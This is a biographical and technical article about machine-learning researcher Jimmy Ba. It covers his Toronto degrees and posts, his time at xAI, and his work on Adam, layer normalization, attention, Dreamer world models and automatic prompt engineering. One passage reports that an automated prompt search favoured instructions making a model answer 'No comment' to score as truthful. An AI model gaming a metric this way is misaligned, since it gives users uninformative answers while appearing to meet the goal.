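# Jimmy Ba: his research at the University of Toronto and his years at xAI

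## Education, university posts and honours in Toronto

Jimmy Ba, who has also published as Jimmy Lei Ba, is a machine-learning researcher on the computer science faculty of the University of Toronto, where he earned all three of his degrees. His best-known work is Adam, a method for training neural networks that he and Diederik Kingma presented in 2015. He is also first author of "Layer Normalization" (2016), which introduced a way of keeping the signals inside a network on a steady scale. In 2023 he co-founded the AI company xAI with Elon Musk and ten others, and he left in February 2026.

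### Networks, parameters, gradients and optimizers

Most of what follows about Ba's research rests on four ideas. Machine learning lets computers learn behaviour from data, so that no human expert has to program it by hand, according to the outline of a course Ba co-taught (University of Toronto, 2019). A neural network is a program that learns this way and consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function (a common one turns negative sums into zero and leaves the rest alone). The result goes to the units of the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters. They start out more or less random, and training sets them.

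Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. For a photograph, this is a single number, the error, calculated by comparing the network's answer with the correct label. The gradient shows how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly while the others stayed fixed, so a network with a million parameters has a gradient of a million numbers. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all of them in one sweep from the last layer back to the first, which takes much less computation than changing the parameters one at a time.

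An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into changes of the parameters. The simplest one, gradient descent, moves each parameter $w$ a little way against its gradient $g$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g$$

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate, which is hard to choose well. A network with one parameter, $w$, might output $w$ times its input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 10 and $w$ is 3, the output is 6 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising $w$ slightly will lower the error. With a learning rate of 0.05, $w$ rises to 3.8 and the error falls to 5.76. With a learning rate of 0.5, $w$ rises to 11, far past the correct value of 5, and the error increases to 144. A very small rate would avoid overshooting but take many steps.

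Real networks have this problem in every parameter at once, and a step that suits one parameter may be far too large for another. The gradient is also usually noisy, because programmers estimate it from a small random batch of examples. Going through the whole data set before each step would take too long. Adam sets a separate step size for each parameter.

### Degrees and supervisors

Ba's own web page dates his undergraduate degree to 2011 and his master's to 2014. According to the University of Toronto's *Six U of T researchers join Vector Institute*, he earned both degrees and his doctorate in the Edward S. Rogers Sr. Department of Electrical & Computer Engineering. Formally, then, he trained as an engineer and moved to computer science only when that department hired him.

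Accounts of who supervised him differ a little. Ba names only Geoffrey Hinton as supervisor of his doctorate, and names Brendan Frey and Ruslan Salakhutdinov together for his two earlier degrees, without saying who oversaw which. The Vector Institute (2017), a non-profit AI research institute in Toronto, named all three men for all three degrees when it announced his appointment, and the university's news office did much the same. Ba's account is the better one to follow because it is first-hand and more specific. Facebook's fellowship page *Jimmy Lei Ba* (2016) also fits it, describing him as a doctoral student who had "previously worked with" Salakhutdinov and Frey.

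The looser version probably arose because Ba's working relationships with his three supervisors overlapped. His earliest listed paper, from 2013, is with Frey. He was still publishing with both Frey and Salakhutdinov in 2015, well into the doctorate, and his first papers with Hinton date from 2016. Frey (1997) and Salakhutdinov (2009) also appear in the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton's former PhD students*.

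Facebook listed Ba as a third-year doctoral student in 2016, which suggests he started around 2013. He joined Hinton's group soon after it had produced two results that changed their fields, on recognizing speech sounds (2009) and objects in images (2012). But Hinton was also starting to work outside the university. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), he and two of his graduate students founded a start-up in November 2012 and sold its intellectual property to Google in March 2013. From then on he worked half-time for Google, and in January 2014 he became an emeritus professor at Toronto.

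The group still produced doctoral theses from 2013 to 2015, on speech recognition, image generation, and applications to chemistry and language. In 2014 Hinton and four colleagues published the journal paper on dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. The group followed in 2015 with a paper on distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. Much of this work aimed to make networks train better or run with less computation, which was close to what Ba was doing. In his research summary for Facebook, he set out to find learning procedures "beyond the standard back-propagation algorithm" that would let networks reason about complicated images. He also listed model compression and optimization among his interests.

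His main subject, though, was attention, a mechanism by which a network weights some parts of its input more than others at each step. In *Lecture 16* of the Toronto course, Grosse and Ba introduce it through translation. An older kind of translation network converts a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers and writes the translation from that list. Long sentences do not fit well. With attention, the network can refer back to the original sentence as it translates, and it learns which few words matter for the next word it produces. Attention also helps with images, because a network that concentrates on part of a picture can do less computation, and a researcher can see which part it used. Ba claimed both advantages for his models in the Facebook summary.

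Ba's doctoral thesis is called *Learning to Attend with Neural Networks*. Hinton dates it to 2018 and lists it last among the 37 doctorates he had supervised by July 2024.

That date seems to conflict with the announcements of autumn 2017, in which the university and the Vector Institute wrote as if Ba had already completed his doctorate. The university described him as already a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Who are the new U of T Vector Institute researchers* (2017), published that November in the student newspaper *The Varsity*, described him as still working under Hinton. Perhaps he had finished the research and left for MIT before the formalities were completed the next year. Hinton gives the only specific date for the thesis, so 2018 is the year to use.

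### The faculty post

The Vector Institute announced Ba's appointment on October 31, 2017, as one of ten new faculty members. The institute had opened that March with Hinton as its chief scientific adviser, and Frey was among the researchers who helped launch it, so Ba was in effect returning to people he knew. He was to spend a year at MIT before becoming an assistant professor in the University of Toronto's computer science department in August 2018. The professorship was his main post, with Vector as a second affiliation. Ba's own short biography omits the MIT year, and the 2017 announcements don't indicate what he worked on there.

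All three announcements credited Ba with developing Adam but left out Kingma, the paper's first-named author. Readers who know Ba only from such profiles could easily think he invented it alone.

In January 2019, a few months into the job, Ba began teaching the neural networks course with his colleague Roger Grosse. The course was open to undergraduates and graduate students, and each of them taught one section. Both sections were full. About two thirds of the course dealt with supervised learning, where the network trains on examples labeled with the right answer. The rest covered learning without labels and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Of the 22 scheduled lectures, one covered backpropagation and two covered optimization, though the suggested reading for those two did not include the Adam paper.

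On his web page, Ba described the long-term goal of his research as learning how to build machines that can solve problems of any kind and are as efficient and adaptable as people. This was much broader than the aim he gave Facebook in 2016, which was about images. His main interest was still efficient learning algorithms for deep neural networks, which are networks with many layers, and he invited students who wanted to work on learning algorithms and theory to apply.

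### Fellowships and the CIFAR chair

The profile *Jimmy Ba* from CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that runs the country's national AI strategy, has the fullest dated list of his honours. The list begins in his undergraduate years with a university award in natural science and engineering (2009–2010) and his department's award for outstanding students (2009–2011). The department also awarded him a Rogers Scholarship in 2011.

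From 2013 to 2017, Ba was a Junior Fellow of Massey College, a residential college for graduate students at the University of Toronto. Junior fellows are the college's student members and come from all disciplines, so the fellowship is partly an honour and partly membership in a community.

Ba's Facebook fellowship (2016–2018) was a research award for doctoral students in fields that mattered to the company. The Vector Institute's profile *Jimmy Ba* calls him the second student from any Canadian institution to win one, while the university calls him "one of the first". Both also mention a 2015 image-captioning contest in which his team placed highest among the academic labs.

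CIFAR appointed him a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2018, the year he joined the faculty. The chair is a funded research appointment, not a professorship, and Canada created the program to attract AI researchers and keep them in the country. Holders work at a university or institute that already employs them. Ba holds his chair at Vector.

Ba received a Sloan Research Fellowship in computer science in 2023, the same year he helped found xAI. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private American funder, awards the fellowships each year to early-career scientists in the United States and Canada, based on nominations and the judgement of senior researchers in the field. Of his honours, it is probably the one that academics elsewhere would recognize most readily.

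### Leave, promotion and present status

Ba kept his university position while working at xAI, and gained tenure during that time. The University of Toronto's *Department of Computer Science announces promotion of eight faculty members* lists him among those promoted to associate professor with tenure, effective July 1, 2024. CIFAR's profile listed him as a chair "on leave" in December 2024, and Vector's listed him as on leave in September 2025.

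Press reports that call him an associate professor are therefore correct for any date after that. CIFAR and Vector still called him an assistant professor months later, but the department decides the rank, and those two profiles were out of date.

Some press reports also describe Ba as a former OpenAI employee, but there is much less evidence for this. Neither his own biography nor those from the university, Vector and CIFAR mention a job there, and he had little time for one, since he went from his doctorate to MIT and then to the Toronto faculty. A short internship or some consulting would be hard to rule out.

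In March 2026, the month after Ba left xAI, the University of Toronto directory of computer science faculty listed him as an associate professor, with a telephone number, an office, and research interests in deep learning, reinforcement learning and optimization. His entry did not mention a leave, but the directory did not mark anyone as on leave, and it gave the same office, room 290D of the Pratt Building, to another professor, Zhijing Jin. Ba still held his post that month, but the directory does not show whether he had gone back to teaching and supervising students.

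## How Adam and layer normalization work, and how they have held up

Ba co-wrote his two best-known papers as a doctoral student. The Adam paper appeared online in December 2014 and the layer normalization paper in July 2016. Adam controls how far each parameter moves at each training step, and layer normalization controls the size of the signals that pass from one layer to the next.

### How Adam chooses its steps

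Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Suppose one parameter has a gradient of 100 and another 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.001, the first moves by 0.1 and the second by only 0.0001, so no single rate suits both.

Partial remedies already existed. Momentum, from the 1960s, carries over part of the previous step, so that noise in successive gradients tends to cancel. AdaGrad (2011) divides each parameter's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. This evens out differences in gradient scale between parameters, but the sum can only grow, so the steps tend to shrink too soon. RMSProp, which Tieleman and Hinton presented in an online course in 2012, replaces the sum with a running average that gives older gradients less and less weight. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) combines momentum with this running average and adds a correction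 for the first steps.

For each parameter, Adam stores a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square. At step $t$ they become

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

The recommended settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, so $m$ mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and $v$ the last thousand or so. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small early on. Adam corrects this bias by dividing each by the total weight it has given to real gradients so far:

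$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

It then changes the parameter $w$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The default learning rate $\eta$ is 0.001. The tiny number $\epsilon$, by default $10^{-8}$, is there to prevent division by zero.

If the first gradient is 0.1, then $m$ is 0.01 and $v$ is 0.00001. The corrections turn these into 0.1 and 0.01. Dividing 0.1 by the square root of 0.01 gives 1, so the parameter moves down by 0.001, the learning rate. If the first gradient is 100 instead, the corrected averages are 100 and 10,000, and the step is again 0.001.

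If the first gradient is 0.1 and the second is −0.1, the average $m$ becomes 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.001, or about −0.0053 after correction. The corrected $v$ is still 0.01. The parameter moves back up by about 0.000053, or 5% of the learning rate. If the second gradient had also been 0.1, Adam would have taken another full step.

Adam takes long steps when successive gradients have the same sign and short ones when their signs differ. Kingma and Ba loosely called $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ a signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio usually falls near a minimum, where gradients start to change sign, so the steps get shorter even if the learning rate stays the same. The learning rate also roughly limits the step size, which makes it easier to choose a rate in advance. But if a parameter's gradient has been zero for a long time, its first nonzero gradient produces a step about 3.2 times the learning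 rate.

The bias correction matters because $v$ builds up much more slowly than $m$. Without it, the first step would be 3.2 times the learning rate, and larger still with $\beta_2$ closer to 1. Adam stores two extra numbers per parameter.

Kingma and Ba contributed equally to the Adam paper and decided the order of their names by a coin flip over a video call. They thanked Ivo Danihelka and Tom Schaul for the name, which comes from "adaptive moment estimation". A quantity's first two moments are its average and the average of its square. The paper lists Kingma at the University of Amsterdam and OpenAI, which may be why some press reports described Ba as a former OpenAI employee.

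### The original experiments

Kingma and Ba compared Adam with other optimization methods on small problems, tuning the settings of each. With a simple linear classifier on handwritten digits, Adam did about as well as gradient descent with momentum, and both beat AdaGrad. They then tested the methods on film reviews, recording which of the 10,000 most frequent words each review contained. Any one review lacks most of these words, so most gradients are zero. AdaGrad suits such data and beat momentum by a wide margin, and Adam matched AdaGrad.

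Adam made faster progress than the other methods when training a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, using dropout. A more complex method, which estimates how the error surface curves, took 5 to 10 times as long per step and failed with dropout.

Adam's weakest result came from a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, where it was only marginally better than momentum on a standard set of small photographs. Kingma and Ba noticed that $\hat v$ shrank almost to zero after a few passes through the data, so $\epsilon$ dominated the denominator. Adam's main advantage there was that it automatically adjusted the scale of the steps for each layer, which researchers usually did by hand.

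These comparisons mostly measured how quickly the error fell during training. They did not settle how well the trained networks would do on new examples, and doubts about this became the main practical objection to Adam.

### The faulty proof

The paper also included a proof that Adam converges on convex problems, where the error surface is a single bowl. Kingma and Ba bounded Adam's regret, which is the total error over a run minus the total error of the best fixed parameter setting. According to the proof, the average regret per step falls to zero. They acknowledged that the proof did not cover neural networks, whose error surfaces are not convex.

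Adam's convergence proof was wrong. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) traced the mistake to an assumption that a parameter's effective learning rate, $\eta/\sqrt{v}$, never rises. In Adam it can rise, because $v$ falls as the effect of a large gradient fades.

Their counterexample has a single parameter, restricted to values between −1 and 1. One version repeats the gradients 3, −1, −1. These add up to +1, so the parameter should go down to −1. The example doesn't average gradients ($\beta_1 = 0$) and makes $v$ depend mostly on the latest gradient ($\beta_2 = 0.1$). The gradient of 3 immediately raises $v$, so it moves the parameter down by only about 1.05 times the learning rate. $v$ then falls quickly, and the next two gradients move the parameter up by about 0.76 and 0.97 times the learning rate. The parameter therefore rises with every cycle and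 ends at +1, the worst value in its range.

Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails. This condition covers the defaults, not just values like $\beta_2 = 0.1$ that nobody would use to train a network. Their remedy, AMSGrad, uses the largest $v$ so far in its denominator, so the effective learning rate can't rise. In their preliminary tests, it did as well as Adam or better.

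Most people kept using the original Adam. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, explain why this worked. Reddi and colleagues choose the settings first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails, whereas practitioners tune the settings to a given problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed problem, Adam converges if $\beta_2$ is above some threshold and $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$. It reaches a point where the gradient is zero if some setting of the parameters suits every batch, and otherwise only the neighbourhood of such a point. That point need not have the lowest possible error. If $\beta_2$ is too low, Adam can diverge to infinity on some problems.

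The threshold depends on the problem and rises as batches get smaller, so they advise anyone having trouble to raise $\beta_2$, especially with small batches. They also trained classifiers on two image datasets using 2,500 combinations of settings. A high $\beta_2$ gave low error with almost any $\beta_1$, and the error was about 1.4 times larger when both were low. The core of the argument dates from a conference version, *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022).

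Reddi and colleagues were right that the convergence proof was flawed, but the flaw did little damage to the method. Theorists are still studying Adam's convergence, and *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients* (2026) examines it under different assumptions about the error surface and the noise.

### Results on new data, and AdamW

A more practical complaint was that networks trained with Adam did worse on examples they had not seen. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) first showed how this could happen in an artificial problem. Each example has one useful number, equal to its label (+1 or −1), two useless numbers that are always 1, and some markers that no other example shares.

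A classifier trained with plain gradient descent uses the useful number and classifies new examples perfectly. Adam and similar methods even out the step sizes, which here gives the first three numbers the same positive weight. A new example then scores 1 + 2 = 3 if its label is +1 and −1 + 2 = 1 if its label is −1. Both scores are positive, so the classifier labels everything +1 and can be wrong nearly half the time.

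Wilson and colleagues found a milder version of this in real networks. On small photographs, plain gradient descent with random batches reached a test error of 7.65%, against 9.60% for RMSProp, the best of the adaptive methods. In one grammar-parsing task, Adam reached its best score, 91.11, after 6 passes through the data. Gradient descent needed 18 passes to match that score but eventually reached 91.24. Adam might still have been the better choice for that task if time was short.

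In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), Loshchilov and Hutter attributed much of the gap to the way software combined Adam with weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which discourages a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Programmers usually implemented it by adding a penalty on large weights to the error, which adds $\lambda w$ to the gradient, where $w$ is the weight and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With plain gradient descent, this penalty is equivalent to shrinking the weights directly once $\lambda$ is rescaled by the learning rate.

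With Adam they are not, because Adam divides the penalty by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ along with everything else. Take two weights that both equal 1, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the default learning rate. If $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 10 for one and 0.1 for the other, the penalty shrinks the first by about 0.00001 and the second by 0.001, a hundredfold difference that nobody intended. Loshchilov and Hutter's version, AdamW, keeps the decay outside the division. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, it is

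$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda w$$

Both weights now shrink by 0.0001. On image classification, this change cut test error by a relative 15% and made Adam competitive with momentum. It also made the learning rate and the decay easier to tune separately. The same guide gives 0.1 as the typical $\lambda$ for training large language models.

In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) attributed the gap instead to Wilson and colleagues tuning too few of Adam's settings. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\hat v}$, every parameter gets nearly the same divisor, and Adam behaves like momentum. A fully tuned Adam should therefore never do worse than momentum. Choi and colleagues reran the photograph experiment with the original code and reproduced the gap. When they also tuned $\epsilon$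 and the momentum setting, the gap nearly disappeared.

This is good evidence for Adam, but weaker evidence for its default settings. The best $\epsilon$ varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, and the searches took dozens of training runs, too many for a very large model. Adam made little difference on one image classifier. Its advantage was clearest on a transformer, the attention-based design that soon came to dominate the field and is behind today's language models. There, Adam reached the target error in 60% of the steps that momentum needed.

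### Adam's standing in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) gave its Test of Time Award to the Adam paper, which Kingma and Ba had presented there ten years earlier. In its announcement, ICLR called Adam "the default optimizer for countless state-of-the-art models". The runner-up was the paper by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio that introduced a form of attention for translation. Attention is also close to the subject of Ba's thesis.

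The Adam paper had over 230,000 citations in December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, who cite Google Scholar. Some press profiles give a figure of 95,000, which is far too low for that date. It is also doubtful that Adam is the "most-cited paper in AI", since the 2015 paper on residual networks, a way of building very deep networks, usually ranks higher.

Zhang and colleagues also list the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek language models among those trained with Adam. Large language models commonly use a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, well below the original default.

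Adam's most serious challenger is Muon, which Keller Jordan introduced in 2024. While Adam treats each parameter separately, Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the update across the matrix's directions. The tuning experiments by Choi and colleagues are a reason for caution about any claimed speed-up over AdamW, because much of an optimizer's apparent advantage can come from how well the other optimizer was tuned.

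### How layer normalization works

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, wanted to shorten training, which could take days. When the weights in one layer change, the signals entering the next layer change too, often all in the same direction, and that layer has to keep readjusting. Their method fixes the average and the spread of those signals. If a layer has $H$ units and $a_i$ is the weighted sum arriving at unit $i$, then

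$$\mu = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} a_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}(a_i-\mu)^2}, \qquad \bar a_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{a_i-\mu}{\sigma} + b_i$$

The network learns the gain $\gamma_i$ and bias $b_i$, which usually start at 1 and 0. They let it use a different scale where that helps.

The signals 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a mean of 2.5. Their differences from the mean are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the squares of these differences average 1.25, so $\sigma$ is about 1.118. The normalized signals are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The signals 10, 20, 30 and 40 give the same result.

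Batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy published in 2015, uses the same arithmetic on a different set of numbers. For each unit, it calculates the mean and spread of the signal across all the examples in a batch, so an example's result depends on the others in its batch. The method fails with a batch of one, because the signal equals its own mean and becomes zero. A trained network may have to handle a single example, so it needs averages saved from training. Layer normalization uses only the current example and does the same calculation during and after training.

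### From recurrent networks to transformers

In 2016, layer normalization was most needed in recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and apply the same weights at every step, so small changes in scale compound. A signal that grows by 10% per step is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps, and one that shrinks by 10% has almost disappeared. Layer normalization resets the scale at each step. Batch normalization needs separate statistics for each position in the sentence, so if a sentence is longer than any in the training data, it has no statistics for the extra words.

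Ba and colleagues tested layer normalization on six tasks, training several of the networks with Adam. With layer normalization, a network that matched pictures with captions reached its best performance in 60% of the usual time and ranked the right caption first 48.5% of the time, compared with 46.6% without it. On a reading-comprehension task, layer normalization beat a version of batch normalization adapted to recurrent networks. A network that drew digits learned almost twice as fast but ended up only slightly better. In handwriting generation, where sequences averaged about 700 steps and batches held just 8 examples, the benefit was again faster training.

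Layer normalization did less well in convolutional networks, where batch normalization beat it. Ba and colleagues suspected that units near the edge of an image, which are rarely active, shouldn't be averaged with the rest. Convolutional networks dominated image recognition at the time. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) judged that layer normalization had not become as influential as batch normalization, apparently because it was harder to implement.

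That judgement was soon out of date, because the transformer, introduced the same year, used layer normalization throughout. A transformer represents each word, or piece of one, as a list of numbers and can normalize each list separately, so neither the length of the text nor the rest of the batch affects the result. This also suits models that generate one word at a time, or that are so large that each machine can hold only a few examples. *Batch Layer Normalization, A new normalization layer for CNNs and RNN* (2022) notes that layer normalization was increasingly used in language models but still trailed batch normalization in convolutional networks.

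Many language models, including Meta's Llama series, now use a simpler version introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). It skips subtracting the mean and divides each signal by the square root of the average squared signal. The signals 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0.37, 0.73, 1.10 and 1.46. This saves some computation and still keeps the scale steady.

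## Other research and main collaborators

A year before the Adam paper, Ba was studying why some networks are harder to train than others. He later worked on attention, agents that train inside a learned simulator, and language models that write their own instructions.

### Small networks that imitate large ones

By 2013, networks with many layers were outperforming networks with a single hidden layer at recognizing speech and images. One explanation was that a shallow network cannot represent what a deep one learns. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013), Ba and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research tested this by training a shallow network to copy a trained deep one. Caruana had helped develop this kind of copying in 2006 as a way to shrink large models.

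The shallow network learns from the deep network's scores instead of the correct labels. Suppose the deep network gives three possible speech sounds probabilities of 0.000000002, 0.00004 and 0.9999. A shallow network trained on these probabilities learns little except that the third sound is right, because the other two barely affect its error. Ba and Caruana instead used the raw scores that the deep network converts into probabilities, which here are about 10, 20 and 30. From these, the shallow network can also learn that the second sound is a much better guess than the first.

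On a standard set of speech recordings, a shallow network with about 12 million parameters had an error rate of 23.1% when trained on the labels. A shallow network 15 times larger did no better (23.6%), while a network with three hidden layers and 12 million parameters reached 21.9%. Training the small shallow network on the combined outputs of nine deep convolutional networks lowered its error to 21.6%, still well above the combined networks' 18.5%. The small network could therefore represent a function as accurate as the three-layer network's, but ordinary training had not found it.

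The evidence from images was weaker because the shallow network needed a convolutional layer and had far more parameters than the deep networks it copied. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) repeated the image test with similar numbers of parameters and found that the copying network needed several convolutional layers to be accurate. The copying method is now called distillation, and developers often use it to make small language models from large ones.

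### Attention in images and in memory

Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, used attention to write captions for photographs. A convolutional network covers the photo with a 14 × 14 grid and describes each of the 196 positions with a list of 512 numbers. A recurrent network then writes the caption one word at a time. Before each word, it gives every position $i$ a score $e_i$, which depends on what it has written so far, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

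$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

When a model captions a photo of people playing frisbee, its weights just before the word "frisbee" might be 0.7 for the disc, 0.2 for a hand and 0.1 for the grass. Soft attention blends the lists of numbers representing these three parts of the image in those proportions. Hard attention picks one part at random, with a 70% chance of choosing the disc, and ignores the others. For one such photo, the soft version produced "A woman is throwing a frisbee in a park" and the hard version produced "A man and a woman playing frisbee in a field".

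Soft attention is easier to train because a small change in a weight changes the blend slightly, and backpropagation can compute the effect. Backpropagation can't do this through a random pick, so Xu and colleagues trained the hard version with a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards picks that make the correct caption more likely.

Xu and colleagues tested hard and soft attention on Microsoft's COCO collection, with more than 82,000 photos. On BLEU-4, a common measure based on how many short word sequences a caption shares with human ones, hard attention scored 25.0 and soft attention 24.3, while an earlier Google system that combined several networks scored 24.6. The gain was clearer on another measure, METEOR, where soft attention scored 23.9 and the best earlier system 20.7. They suspected that some of this gain came from other choices they had made in training. Ba's team probably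 used a version of this system in the 2015 captioning contest.

The weights also help explain mistakes. When the soft version captioned a photo of a woman holding a doughnut as a woman holding a clock, a researcher could see which part of the photo it had relied on for the word "clock". Soft attention was the kind that stayed in use, and two years later the transformer used it in every layer.

With Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, the subject became memory. A recurrent network normally holds what it has just read in the signals of its hidden units, which may be only a few dozen numbers. Ba and Hinton's team added a second table of weights, $A$, which changes at every step and gradually fades. If $h$ is the list of current signals, then

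$$A \leftarrow 0.95\,A + 0.5\,hh^{T}$$

where $hh^T$ is the table of products of every pair of signals. Multiplying $A$ by a new list of signals gives a sum of the earlier lists, each weighted by how well it matches the new one. This works like attention to the past, but the network doesn't have to keep separate copies of what it has read. A list from ten steps earlier counts about 60% as much as a fresh one.

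In the main test, a network read strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c" and had to give the digit that followed the first "c", here 9. With 20 hidden units, the network with fast weights had an error rate of 1.81%, compared with 60.81% for a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading recurrent design of the time. With 100 units, neither network made mistakes, so the advantage was in small networks. Hinton and David Plaut had proposed fast weights in 1987. The idea returned in 2021, when Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber showed that a variant of the transformer's attention that needs less computation works in much the same way.

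### Dreamer and world models

Ba worked with Danijar Hafner on Dreamer, a series of agents that can practise in a world model, which is a learned simulator of an environment. The simulator is useful because an agent that learns by trial and reward may need millions of attempts, which is slow in a game and can be dangerous with a robot.

Dreamer first acts in the real environment and stores the images, actions and rewards. Its world model compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code and reward from the chosen action. A second network, the actor, then learns to choose actions in sequences of about 15 steps predicted by the world model. These sequences consist of codes, so the computer can run thousands at once without generating images. A third network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would come after the sequence ends, so that the actor's training also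 accounts for later rewards. The improved actor then returns to the real environment, and the new data it collects makes the world model more accurate.

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) tested the first version of Dreamer on 20 simulated control tasks. Its average score after 5 million steps was 823, compared with 332 for its predecessor, PlaNet. The best method without a world model scored 786 after 100 million steps. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes an actor that learned entirely inside the world model and reached human-level performance on a set of 55 Atari games.

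The third version appeared in January 2023, before xAI existed, as *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. The journal *Nature* published a revised paper in April 2025. In it, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. Inputs and rewards can be tiny in one task and huge in another, so Dreamer compresses large input numbers with the function

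$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

This turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9. Dreamer predicts rewards on a similarly stretched scale. In this version, Hafner and colleagues replaced Adam with a close relative called LaProp because they had seen occasional instability with Adam.

In their best-known test, Dreamer had to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft. A player must first obtain a series of items, from a log to an iron pickaxe, and Dreamer earned one point for each of 12 milestones. It found diamonds in all ten training runs, without human examples. Each run took nine days on one graphics processor. OpenAI's earlier agent, VPT, learned from recordings of human play and then needed 720 processors for nine days.

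That comparison somewhat favors Dreamer, because VPT used a mouse and keyboard, as a person would, while Dreamer could craft an item with a single command and broke blocks faster than the normal game allows. At normal speed, an untrained agent would have had to hold down the same button for hundreds of steps to break a block. Hafner and colleagues estimated its chance of breaking one block of wood at about 1 in $10^{560}$.

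The Dreamer series has continued without Ba. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded play, without letting it play the game during training. Using ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, it found a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long games. Other researchers are also developing the method. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) is a version whose world model learns without reconstructing images.

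### Language models that write their own instructions

In 2022, a small change in the wording of a request could make a language model much better or worse at a task. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022), which lists Ba as the last author, presented a way to optimize the wording, called Automatic Prompt Engineer. The method couldn't rely on gradients, because companies often let outsiders use a model without giving them access to its parameters. Instead, it gives a language model a few solved examples and prompts it for instructions that could have produced the answers. It collects about 50 suggestions, has a model follow each one on the examples, and keeps the instruction that gives the most correct answers.

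The chosen instructions did at least as well as human ones on all 24 language tasks, which included forming plurals and finding rhymes. Leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of scores, the method averaged 0.810 and the human instructions 0.749. "Human-level" is slightly generous, though, because the human instructions came from an existing data set rather than from experts who had tuned them for this model. The method also matched or beat the human instruction on 17 of 21 harder tasks.

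Zhou and colleagues also used the search to improve on the well-known trick of beginning the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". It found "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ...", which raised accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 78.7% to 82.0%.

The method could also find instructions that scored well for the wrong reason. When Zhou and colleagues searched for instructions that made answers more truthful, some of the highest-scoring ones led the model to reply "No comment", which is never false but gives little information. Later tools extended automatic search to whole chains of requests. The step-by-step phrase matters less now because developers train models to reason that way without being asked.

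### Other optimization methods

Ba also worked with Roger Grosse and James Martens on optimizers that, unlike Adam, account for how the best change to one parameter depends on changes to others. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and therefore a million weights, a table of all these interactions would have a trillion entries. Kronecker-factored methods approximate it with two tables of a million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Martens and Grosse introduced the approach in 2015. Ba co-wrote a 2017 paper with both of them on spreading the work across several machines, and a 2018 paper with Martens and Matthew Johnson on recurrent networks. These methods can need fewer steps than Adam, but they are more complicated and did not replace it.

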